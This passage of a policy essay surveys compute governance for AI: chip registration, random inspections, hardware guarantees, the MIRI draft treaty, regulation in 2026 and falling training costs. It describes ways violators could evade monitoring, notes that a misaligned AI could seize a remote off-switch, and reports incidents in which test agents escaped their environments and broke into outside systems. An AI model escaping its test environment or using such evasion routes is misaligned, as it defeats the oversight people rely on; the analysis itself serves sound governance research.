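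World government does far worse in this comparison. On Caplan's estimates, which cover a thousand years, moving from a stable number of countries to a single one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If tyranny counts as half as bad as catastrophe, that is equivalent to about 12.5 points of catastrophe risk, which outweighs the benefit of eliminating a 10% risk of catastrophe over the same period. Someone who puts the risk from rogue AI at 50% could still accept a world government on these numbers if it removed at least a quarter of that risk.

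## The case for controlling AI chips

Governments could try to prevent rogue AI by controlling the chips it needs. This is a middle course between leaving AI unregulated and watching everyone, because inspectors would track only the machines that train or run the most powerful systems, rather than people. If inspectors watched little else, chip control would add less to the risk of tyranny than Bostrom's freedom tag or a world government.

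### Why chips can be governed

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a standard unit, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed to work out the most computing an owner could do.

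The supply chain also has a few narrow points:

- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.
- TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.
- Nvidia designs over 90% of the GPUs in data centres.
- Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need, according to Scher and colleagues.

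An agreement that bound these companies and their governments would cover most new chips, but not all, because China is developing its own supply chain.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, however. The same hardware can train a medical model or a dangerous one, and the two training runs may differ only in their code and data. Chip control therefore needs several steps after the chips leave the factory.

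### From the factory to the data centre

The first step in controlling AI chips is to register them. Makers often burn a serial number into each chip, and an authority could record that number and each time the chip is sold, transferred or scrapped. Chips that people already own are harder to register, because officials would have to find them through sales records, compulsory declarations and tips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because a secret site may be hard to find and several small ones could train a model together.

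The authority then has to know where the chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, a chip could show its location by answering servers around the world, using a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But an owner who extracted the key could put it in another device, which would answer from the approved site while the chip was used elsewhere.

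Large clusters would have to be in data centres that the authority knows about. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into these data centres, but they could keep ownership and use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors must next distinguish training from inference. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which can amount to hundreds of gigabytes at each step for a large model, while a chatbot mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting a group of chips, such as 128, communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a larger training run. New methods of distributed training could weaken this distinction.

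Inspectors can check declared runs using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun parts of the work on a cluster that both sides trust. If they confirm 700,000 chip-hours, the other 20,000 could have produced only about 3×10^22 FLOP. That would rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP at this site, but the site could still have contributed a small part of such a run spread over many sites.

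The last step is to act on violations. A government can fine a company, stop its supply of chips or order a cloud provider to stop serving it. It could also require chips that stop working when their licence expires. Making another state comply is much harder than making a company comply.

### Random inspections

Inspectors need to examine only some of the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that each chip save a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments. The chip would also compute a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing it, and store that code where the owner can't alter it. The owner would have to provide a record of the training run that produced those weights. A snapshot from one chip could be enough to reveal a false record or a run that broke the rules.

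Suppose a forbidden run leaves such snapshots on a share q of all chips. The chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors therefore need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of revealing a forbidden run, inspectors need to examine 230 chips for a 90% chance of catching it, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. Larger runs use more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching each forbidden run within 30 days, assuming the world had ten million H100s and each saved a snapshot every ten days on average.

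| Size of the run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 3×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 77,000 |
| 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 6,000 |
| 1.3×10^28 FLOP | 58 |

Faster chips make more inspections necessary, because a forbidden run then needs fewer chips. If chips were three times as fast, catching frontier runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 random inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Catching smaller runs would cost much more, since a limit ten times lower would require about 2,300 inspectors.

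The scheme also has gaps that more inspectors wouldn't close. Owners use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit offers no reliable way to distinguish this from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetected.

### Six layers of verification

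Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the uses a state declares and making sure there are no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers to catch violations that involve thousands of chips running for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its activity for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
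| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | The best versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors probably need separate trusted clusters to rerun the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
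| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal hidden sites | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6). The real figure would probably be lower because the layers can fail together. For example, a project with only a few dedicated staff might evade both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

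Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that people could probably get around the first three layers until the technology improves substantially. The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation.

### Chips that enforce rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would build checks and rules into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It has access to all the data and instructions that go in and out. It signs its reports and encrypts them so that only the intended recipient can read them. A tamper-proof enclosure protects the guarantee processor and the AI chip, for instance by destroying the chip if someone breaks in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)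 adds a reliable clock, which the device needs for time-based rules, such as an expiring licence.

The guarantee processor can either just report what the chip has done or, in a stronger form, stop the chip from breaking a rule. One such rule could block any large training run until several states have all signed it, each with its own digital key. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person to open. They present the idea as speculative and say that only extreme risks might justify it.

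Buterin's soft pause uses signatures in a similar way, but the same signatures unlock every device. A rule about individual runs would be more precise, because states could approve a medical model and block a more dangerous one. It would also give them more to fight over, since a state could withhold its signature to hold back a particular rival or extract a trade concession.

Rival states would have to trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the states design it together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to slip in a hidden weakness. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could build its own guarantee processor. The device would contain both and lock unless their outputs matched. The paper also discusses requiring a consensus of approvers to change the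 device's rules, with a basic set of rules to fall back on.

They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance drops to about 10% with 100 compromised devices and 0.1% with one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training, which takes many chips, than at preventing theft of a model's weights.

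### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 is the most detailed proposal for controlling chips. It would require any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Monitoring of new chips would start during manufacture, and any factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making them. Chips would stay switched off if inspectors couldn't verify how they were used.

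The draft treats training runs according to their size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. They deliberately set the ban's threshold below the frontier, so the ban would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3×10^24 FLOP.

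The table shows how the cluster limit and the training limits fit together. It assumes that an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 79 years. The table divides that time among more chips and ignores the time lost to coordinating them.

| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
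|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need only two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their rated speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit. On either estimate, the largest cluster that can escape monitoring is too slow to be practical for a banned training run.

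The limit is less effective against existing models. Sixteen H100s could exceed the draft's cap on further training in six months, or in about ten weeks on the faster estimate. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to hold the weights of the largest open models. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could run one of those models and modify it substantially. The draft depends on stopping AI development before any existing model is dangerous enough for this to matter.

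Chip control is probably most vulnerable to a hidden site with about 1,000 chips, which could complete a banned training run in a month. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors would find such a site. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate sites with fewer than 100.

### What inspectors would learn

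These schemes don't require surveillance in people's homes. Shavit's proposal excludes personal computers, and he considers policing them unacceptable. He also points out that his system couldn't detect small training runs, which limits how far an authoritarian government could misuse it.

Companies would reveal more. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector could learn how much compute a training run used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks and how the model scored on agreed tests. Cryptography and joint checks should keep the data and weights themselves secret. Cloud companies can count a customer's chip-hours without looking at their code, but they might have to check who the customer is, who owns the business and what the chips are for, much as banks check people who open accounts.

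The MIRI draft is more intrusive. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to report all its training code and data and give the treaty body's staff supervised access to them. Inspectors couldn't remove storage devices or data from the site, but they could remember valuable ideas. The data might also include medical records or private messages. A chip inspector who worked for a rival state would have an obvious reason to look for useful information as well as violations.

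Monitoring inference could bring inspectors closer to ordinary users. If an existing model could help someone make a pathogen, checking the size of new training runs would no longer be enough, and somebody would need to know what people were asking the model to do. AI companies already monitor some requests for this purpose. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason for an early halt, because controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. This is a good reason to control training early if a government is going to control AI at all, but delay also makes chip control less of a middle course.

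### Smuggling, tampering and dependence

Smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. Even 100,000 is a problem. In one place, they could complete a banned run in seven hours, but they would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling, so somebody would probably notice. A careful violator could instead divide them among 100 sites, each of which would draw only about 1.3 megawatts and could do a banned run in a month. The risk therefore depends on the number of chips outside the system, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

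The draft proposes looking for smuggled chips through sting operations, informants and checks on the repair trade. These methods could work well against criminals, but they are less reliable against a government that wants the chips and controls the police who are supposed to find them.

Owners could also tamper with chips. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but he expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can see. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, therefore recommends tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware as the standard, by analogy with the IAEA's inspections. That may be enough to deter secret training, since a violator would fear later discovery, but not to protect model weights, because nobody can recall stolen weights after discovering the damage.

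States that don't make chips have a different objection. A system built on a few suppliers gives the governments that control them power over everyone else's AI. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to join, but a poorer country might reasonably see it as a threat. The imbalance would be worse if chips had a remote off switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI could also take over the switch.

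They recommend that an authority leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect private information, give people procedural rights and regularly review which chips it still needs to control. They also concede that chip control would miss specialized models that need little compute, some of which could be dangerous.

### What is ready

In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

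| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for spotting large sites, but it can't identify AI training by itself |
| Software that recognizes training | Deployable where the owner cooperates, with 95% accuracy in tests, but unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
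| Meters in the chip that count its operations | Still need research |

H100s already have counters that track their operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and add it to existing chips. A firmware update could in principle let chips report their location, but Scher and colleagues noted in late 2025 that the chips didn't yet have the necessary firmware and that owners could decline to install it.

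Existing law also falls well short of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The United States introduced a reporting requirement in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

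American export controls act on the chips directly. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Ansari, the controls have no built-in way to verify who is using a chip after its sale or to detect its diversion through a third country. They can make large clusters harder to assemble but provide no way to check whether a cluster is harmless.

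Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments could start with inspectors, cameras, slower network connections and compulsory registers, and switch off any chips they couldn't check. A regime that began this way would rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, because methods for monitoring people are ready sooner than methods for monitoring only machines. It could become less intrusive as the hardware improved, if the authority were willing to give up the earlier methods.

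## Control regimes from least to most invasive

Possible regimes range from courts making companies pay for harm their AI has already done to police watching everyone, with chip control near the middle. The table orders eight regimes by how many people would be watched and how much of their lives inspectors would see.

| Regime | Under watch | Who decides | Force behind it | Rogue AI it could stop | When it isn't enough |
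|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liability and incident reporting | AI companies, mostly after an accident | Courts and regulators | Damages and fines | One that escapes through carelessness | The harm is irreversible or too large to pay for |
| 2. Audits and transparency duties | A few large developers | Regulators and outside auditors | Fines, loss of market access | One whose faults show up in tests | The AI hides its faults, or an unaudited developer builds it |
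| 3. Export controls and cloud customer checks | Chip buyers and cloud customers | Governments of chip-making countries, cloud companies | Refused sales, prosecution | One built by a group that can't get chips any other way | Smugglers supply chips, or an approved customer is the danger |
| 4. Monitoring of large data centres | Owners of the largest sites | Governments or a treaty body | Inspections, orders to shut down | One that needs a large site to train or run | Many small sites train a model together |
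| 5. Training caps, with small clusters gathered in | Anyone with more than a few advanced chips | A few governments acting together | Shutdowns, sanctions, possibly military strikes | One that takes more compute than the cap allows | Better algorithms make dangerous training cheap |
| 6. Research limits and tracking of researchers | Thousands of researchers, perhaps many more | A treaty body and national agencies | Lost funding, fines, prison | One that depends on undiscovered methods | A small team works in secret, or AI does the research |
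| 7. Monitoring of inference and consumer hardware | AI users and owners of capable computers | Governments, through AI, chip and internet companies | Blocked accounts, limits on sales, seizures | A copy of an existing model | Copies run on machines nobody can see |
| 8. General surveillance of people | Everyone | A state or world authority | Police | One that somebody is about to release | The AI escapes from a lawful laboratory |

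A regime can be forceful without being very invasive. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. This would be drastic, and they think one state might impose it alone as a last resort, but inspectors would need to watch only a few dozen factories.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

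In late 2026, the binding rules on AI developers mostly required reporting and transparency. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. As passed, it doesn't require an outside audit.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

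By then the Commission had actual escapes to ask about. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when an agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that many experts think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official disagrees, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts agree with the experts, the Act won't cover escapes that happen before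 release, when the developer may know least about what its model can do.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Stricter reporting duties alone can't solve this, since a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

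The US federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

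The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but the companies are still subject to ordinary law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of the companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI.

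Two companies have also given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

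OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Embedded evaluators may learn more than a regulator who sends written questions, but the companies choose them, and a less careful developer doesn't have to admit any.

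In late 2026, regulation therefore fell somewhere between incident reporting and compulsory audits, and the United States also had export controls on chips. None of these rules caps training or puts inspectors in data centres.

### Limits on research

A cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. They also worry about sudden jumps, and about alternatives to today's deep learning that might need very little compute. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too.

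The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI would restrict research into:

- making general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train
- training AI across scattered sites, or in ways designed to evade the compute limits
- improving the manufacture of AI chips
- designing faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. A division of the treaty body would decide which restricted topics to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and it could revise these categories later. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Officials would have much more discretion than they do when counting chips, because they would have to judge whether an idea was too useful.

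To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. Barnett and colleagues list more intrusive options, including tracking key researchers' locations and monitoring their computers. They think governments could track people with existing technology, but monitoring research activity would take significant work.

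The number of people under watch would depend on where officials drew the line. Scher and colleagues give rough sizes for several groups.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Researchers at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

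Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the top researchers. For hardware, they suggest that watching the companies may be cheaper than watching their staff, because a small group could not build a chip factory. Tracking several hundred people would resemble the checks governments already make on staff with access to military secrets, but tracking everyone at the field's conferences would put a whole profession under surveillance, including students who may never work on a frontier model.

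Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government took *The Progressive* to court over its plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether the law violates free speech is still unsettled. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. Paying AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might also win them over. But much of the relevant AI knowledge is already in private hands, as encryption was when the US government failed to contain it.

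Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a few people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware. Tracking researchers would become much less useful if AI could do the research itself. Developers could train their models to refuse such work, and Barnett and colleagues consider this technically ready. But users can remove the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, and officials would then have to watch what the models were doing.

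### Monitoring inference and home computers

Barnett describes two ways to control the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as weapons design or AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Checking the model intrudes less on privacy, because an inspector would need to know which model someone was using but not what they asked it. But this check wouldn't help if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

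The number of people affected would depend on where the model's weights were. If the developer had kept them in a few secure data centres, governments could guard the weights and monitor those sites, an approach that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. Software might still screen users' requests, but nobody would have to inspect users' computers. If the weights were public, the controls would have to cover every machine able to run the model.

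Scher and Thiergart also consider how much hardware inspectors would have to monitor to prevent forbidden training. Monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if everything goes well, but they think it more likely that inspectors will have to cover many more. A training run that needs 100,000 H100 chips could be split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if splitting it added 30% to the cost, a determined state could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Most data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large enough site would spend much of their time at places with no AI chips.

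Controls could extend to consumer hardware next if people learned to train AI on pooled gaming GPUs, much as cryptocurrency miners pool theirs. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool, so this danger alone may not justify monitoring every gamer. Laptops are harder to control because one person can already run a small model on one without accomplices. Scher and Thiergart think governments might have to monitor laptops too if small models became dangerous.

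It isn't clear how they would do this. Barnett and colleagues mention limiting sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs and requiring monitoring of some hardware, but they say these measures lack even working prototypes. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic of distributed training, though skilled violators might disguise it, and a laptop running a model offline would produce none. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and say it would be morally undesirable in any case.

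Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from a halt, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous uses need very little compute. People who accept a halt on the understanding that inspectors will leave their laptops alone are therefore relying on the halt to come before either condition is met.

### Whether each step leads to the next

The early steps toward more invasive control are political choices, because no technical development forces a government that has liability laws to require audits, or one that requires audits to inspect data centres. Barnett says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be relevant to regimes based on liability or company reports, as long as governments accept less assurance and less safety. People who fear central control may still object to mild rules, because each could make a more invasive rule easier to adopt.

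Moving from monitoring to a cap is also a choice, but it is easy to carry out. Barnett observes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that built this infrastructure only to check safety practices would still give its successors the means to decide who may train AI.

A lasting cap creates technical pressure for more control. As algorithms improve, governments must restrict research, keep lowering the cap and monitoring smaller clusters, or accept that the cap will stop working. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades without limits on research. That delay is hard to reconcile with the estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, which over ten years would make existing chips about 59,000 times as effective for training. Progress might slow if researchers had no new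 chips for their experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for the delay to last decades.

Early limits on training and research are invasive, but they could remove the need for inference monitoring, which is more invasive. If a secret project trained a dangerous model anyway, people would face monitoring of their computers as well as the restrictions on research.

The technical changes that push governments towards stricter control are hard to undo. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but classes states' refusal to accept inspections and their unwillingness to enforce the rules as reversible. Governments that delay might therefore become willing to impose a cap only after it is no longer enough.

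Barnett expects that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, but he doesn't propose general surveillance as a replacement. Even then, governments wouldn't have to watch everyone. They could decide that prevention had failed and put their effort into defence.

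## How many actors could build dangerous AI as costs fall

The first premise in the case for central control is that many actors will be able to build dangerous AI. In 2026 only a few companies can train a frontier model, but matching any given model gets cheaper every year. How fast the cost falls determines how long an authority could protect people by watching those few companies, and how long defenders have to prepare.

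### What makes a capability cheaper

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability because algorithms and training data improve. A dollar also buys more compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The cost of training a model to classify photographs from a standard test set with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

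A developer can save even more through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which has to exist first. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up but does little to advance the frontier.

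Anyone who obtains released or stolen weights avoids the cost of the original training. Distributed training lets someone combine chips at many sites instead of using one large data centre, but it saves no compute.

### How fast the cost is falling

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers measured different things.

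The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study Ho co-led of models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes post-training, in which developers refine the model, for example by teaching it to reason step by step.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training and distillation. For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each level was about 60-fold.

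The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one capability level, where the record fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. That rate was so high partly because the record started with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and a model that used much less came out about a week later. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold. Scher's estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A commenter who called his method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one capability level, which is not far from Scher's estimate.

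Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He warns that few developers publish how much compute they used, and that some train their models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure capability.

The higher estimates are probably more relevant to the number of dangerous actors, because they measure how quickly others can match an existing capability. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that the cost of doing so may fall faster than the frontier advances.

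### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, a hundred times the limit in the treaty that MIRI drafted. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until the run fits under a limit of 10^24 FLOP is

log(10^26 / 10^24) / log r

The table gives this time for several rates, along with the time until the run becomes small enough for modest hardware to finish in a year. As before, it assumes an H100 chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The gaming card in the last column is a tenth as fast, and the table doesn't account for its limited memory.

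| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits under 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s could do it in a year | One gaming card could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.6 years | 10.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If a government adopted the treaty's limits but allowed research to continue, then at Ho's rate someone could legally train the model on an unmonitored cluster in less than three years. To keep the same safety margin, the government would have to cut the limit tenfold every year, and it would soon be restricting small runs that are harmless today.

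Cheaper chips shorten these times for anyone with a fixed budget. If the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a hundredfold fall in cost takes 3.2 years instead of 4.2 at the slowest rate. At the fastest rate, cheaper chips make almost no difference.

The number of actors this would add is harder to estimate. Finishing the original run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $900 million at 2025 prices. If the compute needed fell a hundredfold, the run would take 290 chips, or about $9 million. If ten organizations could afford the original price, and that number grew in proportion as the price fell, a thousand could afford the lower one. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions that each actor has a 1% yearly chance of trying and defenders stop 90% of attempts, the yearly chance of at least one success would rise from about 1% to 63%.

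That calculation probably overstates the danger, because money isn't the only barrier. Training a large model is still difficult engineering, and most organizations with $9 million have no reason to build anything dangerous. But a few exceptions among the thousand would be enough to create a danger, and an inspector would not know in advance which they were.

### Whether small developers benefit equally

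The times in the table also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier research implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small training runs and surveyed research on the others, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Over 11 years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for a 22,000-fold gain.

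They found that much of the difference came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16 FLOP. A developer with little compute therefore gained much less from it than a large company did. The 2024 study had looked for such effects and found them negligible.

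This is more reassuring about laptops than about secret clusters, because a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is large enough to benefit from innovations that work best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of that, and extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also thinks much of the recent improvement came from better data, which the experiments didn't test.

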